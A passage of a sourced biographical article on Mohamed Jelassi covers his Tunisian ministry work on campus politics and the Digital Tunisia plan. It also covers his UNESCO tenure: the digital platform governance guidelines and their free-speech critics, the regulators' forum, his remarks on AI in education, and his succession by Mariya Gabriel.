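Jelassi opposed political meetings on campus as well. In March 2014 a group that included outsiders had tried to hold a rally with loudspeakers at the University of Kairouan. Students tried to drive them out, the two sides fought with stones and knives, and the police used tear gas. Jelassi argued that under the dictatorship students had nowhere but the campus for politics, whereas now any party could meet anywhere.

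The fight at Kairouan is a good reason to keep out armed groups and loudspeakers, but a weaker reason to stop every political meeting. Students had only recently regained the freedom to organise. A court dissolved the General Tunisian Union of Students in 1991, and the union became legal again in December 2013. According to Noon Post (2016), it published a programme in February 2014 that called for respect for political pluralism inside the university. The union agreed with Jelassi on some points, since the programme also condemned violence and called for student unions to be separate from parties, but the programme was not a reply to him.

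### Telecoms and the digital plan

Jelassi's main ICT project was Digital Tunisia 2018, a national plan for the digital economy. The French finance ministry's DG Trésor (2018) put its budget at 5.5 billion dinars, a third of it public money. The plan covered internet networks, online public services, e-business and offshoring (attracting call centres and similar work from foreign companies). Zawya (2016) dates the launch to 2014, but some of the projects went back to 2012.

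He also prepared a decree, which Jomaa signed on 3 November 2014, on a council to choose the plan's projects and make sure they were completed. The decree replaced one that the previous ICT minister, Mongi Marzoug, had proposed a year earlier. Smaller measures included new rules for companies that design and install networks, published in the Journal Officiel de la République Tunisienne's *Décret n° 2014-2152 du 19 mai 2014* (2014). In January 2015, a few weeks before he left office, he opened a data centre for the state-controlled operator Tunisie Telecom, where companies could rent computing and storage. According to L'Économiste maghrébin (2015), he said it would help attract foreign investment.

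The council did not meet until May 2015, under the next prime minister, Habib Essid. Ben Youssef (2015), in an article for the Tunisian site Nawaat, recalled that Jomaa and Jelassi had promised an inclusive body, but the council had nine members from the state, nine from business, and none from civil society or the technical community. Ben Youssef also saw conflicts of interest, because some members had links to companies already working on the plan's projects. Jelassi's successor, Noomane Fehri, was responsible for choosing the business members, so this criticism applies mainly to him.

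Fehri's ministry extended the plan to 2020, aiming to create 100,000 jobs and double the digital economy to 9 billion dinars. Some of the infrastructure followed in April 2016, when the three mobile operators launched 4G services. Each had paid about 160 million dinars for its licence.

Most of the plan had not been carried out by 2017. In L'Économiste maghrébin (2017), Anouar Maarouf, then the minister in charge, said that only 5 per cent of the 72 projects identified since 2012 were complete, while 20 per cent were under way and 75 per cent were still ideas. He blamed slow funding, unclear responsibilities and an ineffective steering body. Maarouf was presenting a new approach, so he had a reason to be hard on the old one. Jelassi had a year to work on the plan and his successors had two more, so he was only partly responsible for the poor results. But the steering body was probably the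 council his decree had set up, which was supposed to prevent this kind of delay.

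## Assistant Director-General at UNESCO from 2021

Jelassi returned to public office six years after he left the Tunisian government. In April 2021 IMD announced that UNESCO had chosen him as Assistant Director-General for Communication and Information, and he took up the post in Paris on 1 July.

His predecessor, Moez Chakchouk, was also Tunisian and left UNESCO to join the government in Tunis. Transport Journal's *From Unesco to the ministry of transport* (2020) reported on 27 August that the prime minister-designate had nominated Chakchouk as transport minister. Managers later described Jelassi as his replacement. UNESCO had opened the competition to outside candidates, so choosing two Tunisians in a row may be a coincidence.

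### What the job involves

UNESCO divides its work among sectors, and an Assistant Director-General usually runs one of them. The member states approve the programme and budget, the Director-General leads the organisation, and the Assistant Director-General turns the sector's part of the programme into projects. UNESCO's vacancy notice for the post, *Assistant Director-General for Communication and Information*, closed in November 2020. It offered a two-year contract and listed government, business and civil society as suitable backgrounds for candidates with senior experience.

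A later UNESCO notice for the same post, *Assistant Director-General for Communication and Information* (2025), describes the job in more detail. The holder manages the staff, represents the Director-General at international meetings, and looks for partners among governments, development banks, companies and charitable foundations. The starting salary is about $246,500 a year.

The Communication and Information Sector promotes freedom of expression, the safety of journalists, independent media and access to information. It also works on digital policy and runs the Memory of the World programme to preserve historical documents. Jelassi knew the digital side well from his career as a professor, telecom chairman and minister, but had much less background in press freedom.

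One of the sector's best-known activities is UNESCO's annual World Press Freedom Prize. Jelassi said in July 2025 that the winners in 2021, 2022 and 2023 had all received the Nobel Peace Prize six months later. Maria Ressa did in 2021, as did Narges Mohammadi, one of the press prize's three winners in 2023, but the 2022 winner, the Belarusian Association of Journalists, did not.

### Drafting the platform guidelines

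The sector's most prominent project in these years was a set of guidelines for governing digital platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Jelassi said people often asked him why UNESCO, which they associated with culture and education, worked on platforms. In a speech on 8 July 2025, recorded in Digital Watch's *Towards a Resilient Information Ecosystem* (2025), he answered that the organisation's founders had given it the task of building peace in people's minds. He argued that online hatred and false stories work against that, and that once people have taken up arms over a false story, it is too late to correct it.

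The project grew out of the Windhoek+30 Declaration of 2021, which called information a public good and asked for more transparency from platforms. UNESCO began consulting in September 2022. It called its first draft a "model regulatory framework", which suggested a text for governments to copy into law. It then renamed the draft "guidelines".

UNESCO published a second draft in early February 2023 and discussed it at Internet for Trust, a conference in Paris, from 21 to 23 February. More than 4,000 people took part in person or online. In a speech later that year, Jelassi (2023) said that the draft had drawn over 3,000 comments from 281 organisations and individuals in 63 countries. A third round of consultation ran from April to June. UNESCO had planned to finish in the middle of the year, but published the final text in November.

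By then the consultation had received more than 10,000 comments from 134 countries, according to UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Governance of Digital Platforms* (2023). The comments came in about 1,540 submissions, an average of six or seven each, so there were far fewer contributors than comments. It was still a large consultation by UNESCO's standards.

Jelassi publicly presented the project and explained its aims. The Guidelines have a foreword by Audrey Azoulay, then Director-General, and do not name Jelassi as an author. They are best treated as UNESCO's work, produced while he led the sector responsible.

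### What states, companies and regulators should do

Under the Guidelines, states should restrict online speech only as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, allows. A restriction must have a basis in law, serve one of the aims the treaty permits, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. States should publish their requests for platforms to remove content. They should not shut down the internet, require platforms to monitor everything users post, or prosecute platform staff over moderation decisions.

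Companies have five main duties:

- to assess the risks that their services pose to human rights, including before elections and major design changes
- to follow human rights standards in designing services and in moderating and recommending content
- to be open about how they do this
- to give users information and tools in their own languages
- to answer for their decisions, including through appeals.

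Removing content should be a last resort. A platform can instead add reliable information, stop recommending a post or cut off its advertising income. The main exceptions are known child abuse material and live broadcasts of terrorist acts, which platforms should remove quickly but preserve securely for investigators.

Regulators should be independent of the government and answer mainly to parliament. Their members should be chosen on merit and, for a reasonable period after leaving, should not work for the companies they oversaw. They should check a platform's systems instead of ruling on individual posts, and an independent court should be able to review any decision on whether a particular post is legal.

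If a platform removes a voter's post during an election campaign, it should tell the voter which rule the post broke and whether a person or a program made the decision, and offer an appeal in the voter's language. The regulator could ask how many such appeals succeed and whether the platform has enough moderators who speak the language. It could act if the platform's system was failing, but it would not order the platform to restore the post.

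The Guidelines are not binding. Jelassi said in 2023 that they "have no legal standing" and were not a model law, and they carry a notice that the opinions in them "do not commit the Organization". UNESCO has stronger instruments, such as conventions, which bind the states that ratify them.

### The free-speech criticism

Many of the strongest critics were organisations that defend freedom of expression. Their main concern was that governments would use UNESCO's good name to justify censorship. In February, the international free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 (2023) pointed out that regulators in many countries are not independent. In those countries, a text that recommends powers for regulators could help the government tighten its control over critics.

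Groups from across Asia and the Pacific made the same argument in a joint letter of 31 May, *UNESCO Guidelines for Regulating Digital Platforms* (Manushya Foundation, 2023). They feared that the text would "rubber stamp" over-regulation and give companies an excuse to comply with illegitimate government requests. They asked UNESCO to pause and commission an independent study of the effects on human rights. Ancla counted 48 organisations behind what was probably the same letter in *Grassroots consultation critical in formulating UNESCO tech platform guidelines* (2023).

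The critics also disputed how open the process was. Jelassi called the Paris conference a "truly inclusive" debate on the draft. Access Now, a digital rights organisation that attended, said in its *UNESCO Guidelines 2.0 feedback form* (2023) that the general discussions were good but there was no actual consultation on the draft. By July, the response from the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and academics, was more mixed. *GNI’s Comments on UNESCO’s Guidelines for Regulating Digital Platforms* (2023) welcomed UNESCO's efforts to improve the process but noted that several digital rights groups felt UNESCO had not taken their input seriously.

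Jelassi's reply was that UNESCO had two principles from the start: to protect the freedoms that the internet had made possible, and to consult as widely as it could. He also said that no single model would suit every country and that some regulators lacked the technical knowledge to deal with platforms without help. UNESCO did not pause, but it did revise the text substantially:

| Objection to the drafts | Final text |
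|---|---|
| Some regulators are not independent | States should consider platform laws that affect free expression only if the regulator can decide independently |
| One approach cannot suit every country | Countries can combine laws with industry self-regulation, but UNESCO still wants as much "convergence" as possible |
| "Harm to democracy" is too vague a reason to act against content | UNESCO had dropped this category by the third draft |
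| Rules for messaging apps could weaken encryption | The choice of which services to regulate should not weaken encryption |
| Regulators should not enforce companies' own speech rules | Regulators can still act against platforms that break their own policies |

The last objection matters because company rules often ban speech that is legal. If a regulator can punish a platform for failing to apply such a rule, the state can indirectly suppress speech that it could not lawfully ban. ARTICLE 19 (2023) raised this objection again in July, but UNESCO left the regulator's power in the final text.

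Some critics were largely satisfied. In *The final text of UNESCO’s Guidelines* (2023), Global Partners Digital welcomed the change of title from "regulating" to "governance", the protection for encryption and the list of states' duties, which the first draft had lacked. The organisation planned to use the guidelines in its campaigns against restrictive laws.

The Guidelines' lack of legal force is a weaker defence than it may seem. UNESCO cannot impose them on anyone, but a government can also adopt the regulator's powers, ignore the condition that the regulator must be independent, and still cite UNESCO. However, such a government would probably restrict speech anyway, and its opponents can now cite the same text against it. Whether the Guidelines help such governments more than their opponents depends on how governments and courts use them. There was little evidence of this by July 2025,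 when Jelassi said that UNESCO was "about to start" pilot projects.

### Dubrovnik and the regulators' forum

UNESCO then brought regulators together. Platforms operate worldwide, while most regulators have authority in only one country, and a small country may struggle even to get a meeting with a large company. Regulators that work together can learn from each other's mistakes and make joint requests.

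The Croatian Agency for Electronic Media hosted a conference on the governance of digital platforms in Dubrovnik from 17 to 19 June 2024, with UNESCO's support. allAfrica (2024) put attendance at over 220 people, including regulators, platforms and civil society groups. It also wrote that Jelassi would represent Tunisia, although he was attending as a UNESCO official. The last day was for regulators, according to *International Conference on the Governance of Digital Platforms*, an account by ALIA, Luxembourg's media regulator.

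The main result was the Global Forum of Networks, which connects existing regional and international groups of regulators. Advanced Television's *UNESCO and media regulators form global regulation network* described it as a direct response to the Guidelines. The forum has no power over platforms or governments. At Dubrovnik, the regulators mainly wanted help collecting and sharing good practice, according to the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF, 2025).

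At the July 2025 session where Jelassi spoke, a French regulator gave an example of what such cooperation can achieve. French-speaking and African networks of regulators had met Meta, X, TikTok and Google in Abidjan and obtained commitments on moderation, transparency and local languages. The networks did this themselves, so the example shows the value of cooperation in general more than that of UNESCO's forum. In 2026 the forum endorsed further commitments, the Global Forum of Networks' *Pretoria Proposition for Action on Digital Platform Governance* (2026), which drew directly on the Guidelines, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Global Forum of Networks, UNESCO Launch Pretoria Proposition for Action*.

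### Artificial intelligence

Jelassi's sector was one of several parts of UNESCO that worked on AI. The 2020 vacancy notice listed AI among the technologies the sector would use to widen access to knowledge. The platform guidelines also cover AI where platforms depend on it. Under them, companies should commission regular outside audits of the programs that moderate and recommend content, and label anything a machine produced without human involvement. The regulators' forum included generative AI in its plan for 2024 to 2026. The Dubai Declaration, on free teaching materials that anyone may adapt, addresses how AI affects them. Zeynep Varoglu, a specialist in Jelassi's sector, presented it in July 2025.

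UNESCO's best-known text on AI is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in November 2021. Jelassi is easily associated with it because he often spoke about AI for UNESCO. He discussed AI ethics, among other subjects, in an interview for the G20 website, *UNESCO offers recommendations for regulation and national policies on AI* (2024). He also commented on the launch of Globalpolicy.ai, a website on AI policy, in Prensa Latina's *UNESCO launches Artificial Intelligence portal*.

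However, the Recommendation was probably the work of another sector. The platform guidelines list it with UNESCO's work in "education, the sciences, and culture", separately from the work on expression and information. Jelassi is also unlikely to have had a large role in it, because he had been in office for less than five months when the member states adopted it. His official biography at the Broadband Commission does not credit him with it.

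Responsibility for AI in schools is less clear. According to the same biography, Jelassi is responsible for UNESCO's strategy on ICT in education, but the organisation also has a section for technology and AI in education. The section's chief, Shafika Isaacs, spoke separately about guidance for governments at a session with Jelassi on 7 July 2025.

His remarks at that session, which appear in Digital Watch's *WSIS Action Line C7 E-learning* (2025), are his fullest statement on AI from that year. He said that schools planning to forbid ChatGPT were making "a losing bet" and that "nobody can stop technological advances." He said some countries had banned the internet in the early 1990s and had since had to allow it.

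The comparison is a good argument against trying to keep AI out of education altogether, but a weaker one against limited bans. Jelassi himself asked how teachers could assess students when ChatGPT can do any homework, and one obvious answer is a supervised exam without it.

He also argued that teachers could no longer be the owners of "truth and knowledge", because on definitions and methods "the system is better than us". He wanted them instead to contribute their own experience, lead discussions and help students draw conclusions. This fits his years of teaching experienced managers with case studies. It may suit young children less well, since they need some basic knowledge before they can discuss a subject or notice that a chatbot is wrong. The next day, in his speech on platforms, he stressed that people must be taught to check their sources, which also applies to chatbots.

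Jelassi saw online learning as a partial answer to teacher shortages, with pupils coming to school two or three days a week. In the transcript, he supports this by saying that Africa's population is growing by 25 per cent a year. The real figure is about 2.5 per cent, and the mistake may be a transcription error, since ChatGPT also appears as "chair GPT". Growth of 2.5 per cent still means many more pupils, but training enough teachers looks much more achievable at that rate.

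### The handover to Mariya Gabriel

UNESCO's member states elected Khaled El-Enany, an Egyptologist and former Egyptian minister, as Director-General on 6 November 2025, with 172 of 174 votes (Orbicom, 2025). He succeeded Azoulay on 15 November. By 2 December UNESCO was advertising Jelassi's post, with a deadline of 2 January.

On 30 January 2026 UNESCO announced that El-Enany had appointed Mariya Gabriel as Assistant Director-General for Communication and Information, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria’s Maria Gabriel appointed assistant director-general of Unesco* (2026). The Bulgarian government had nominated her. She had been Bulgaria's foreign minister and, before that, the European commissioner for the digital economy. BTA's *Mariya Gabriel to Serve as Assistant Director-General for Communication and Information* (2026) reported that she and two other senior appointees would start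 at the beginning of March. One of them, Åsa Regnér, became Deputy Director-General on 2 March, according to OECD's *Åsa Regnér*, so Gabriel may have started on the same day. She was in the post by June, when she spoke at an event in Paris, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO Officials highlight cooperation with China on accessibility* (2026).

A brief search of the web and news found no public record of the date Jelassi left the post or of what he has done since. He was still speaking as Assistant Director-General in July 2025, four years after he started, so UNESCO must have extended his original two-year contract. He may have stayed until Gabriel arrived, or left earlier while a colleague filled in.
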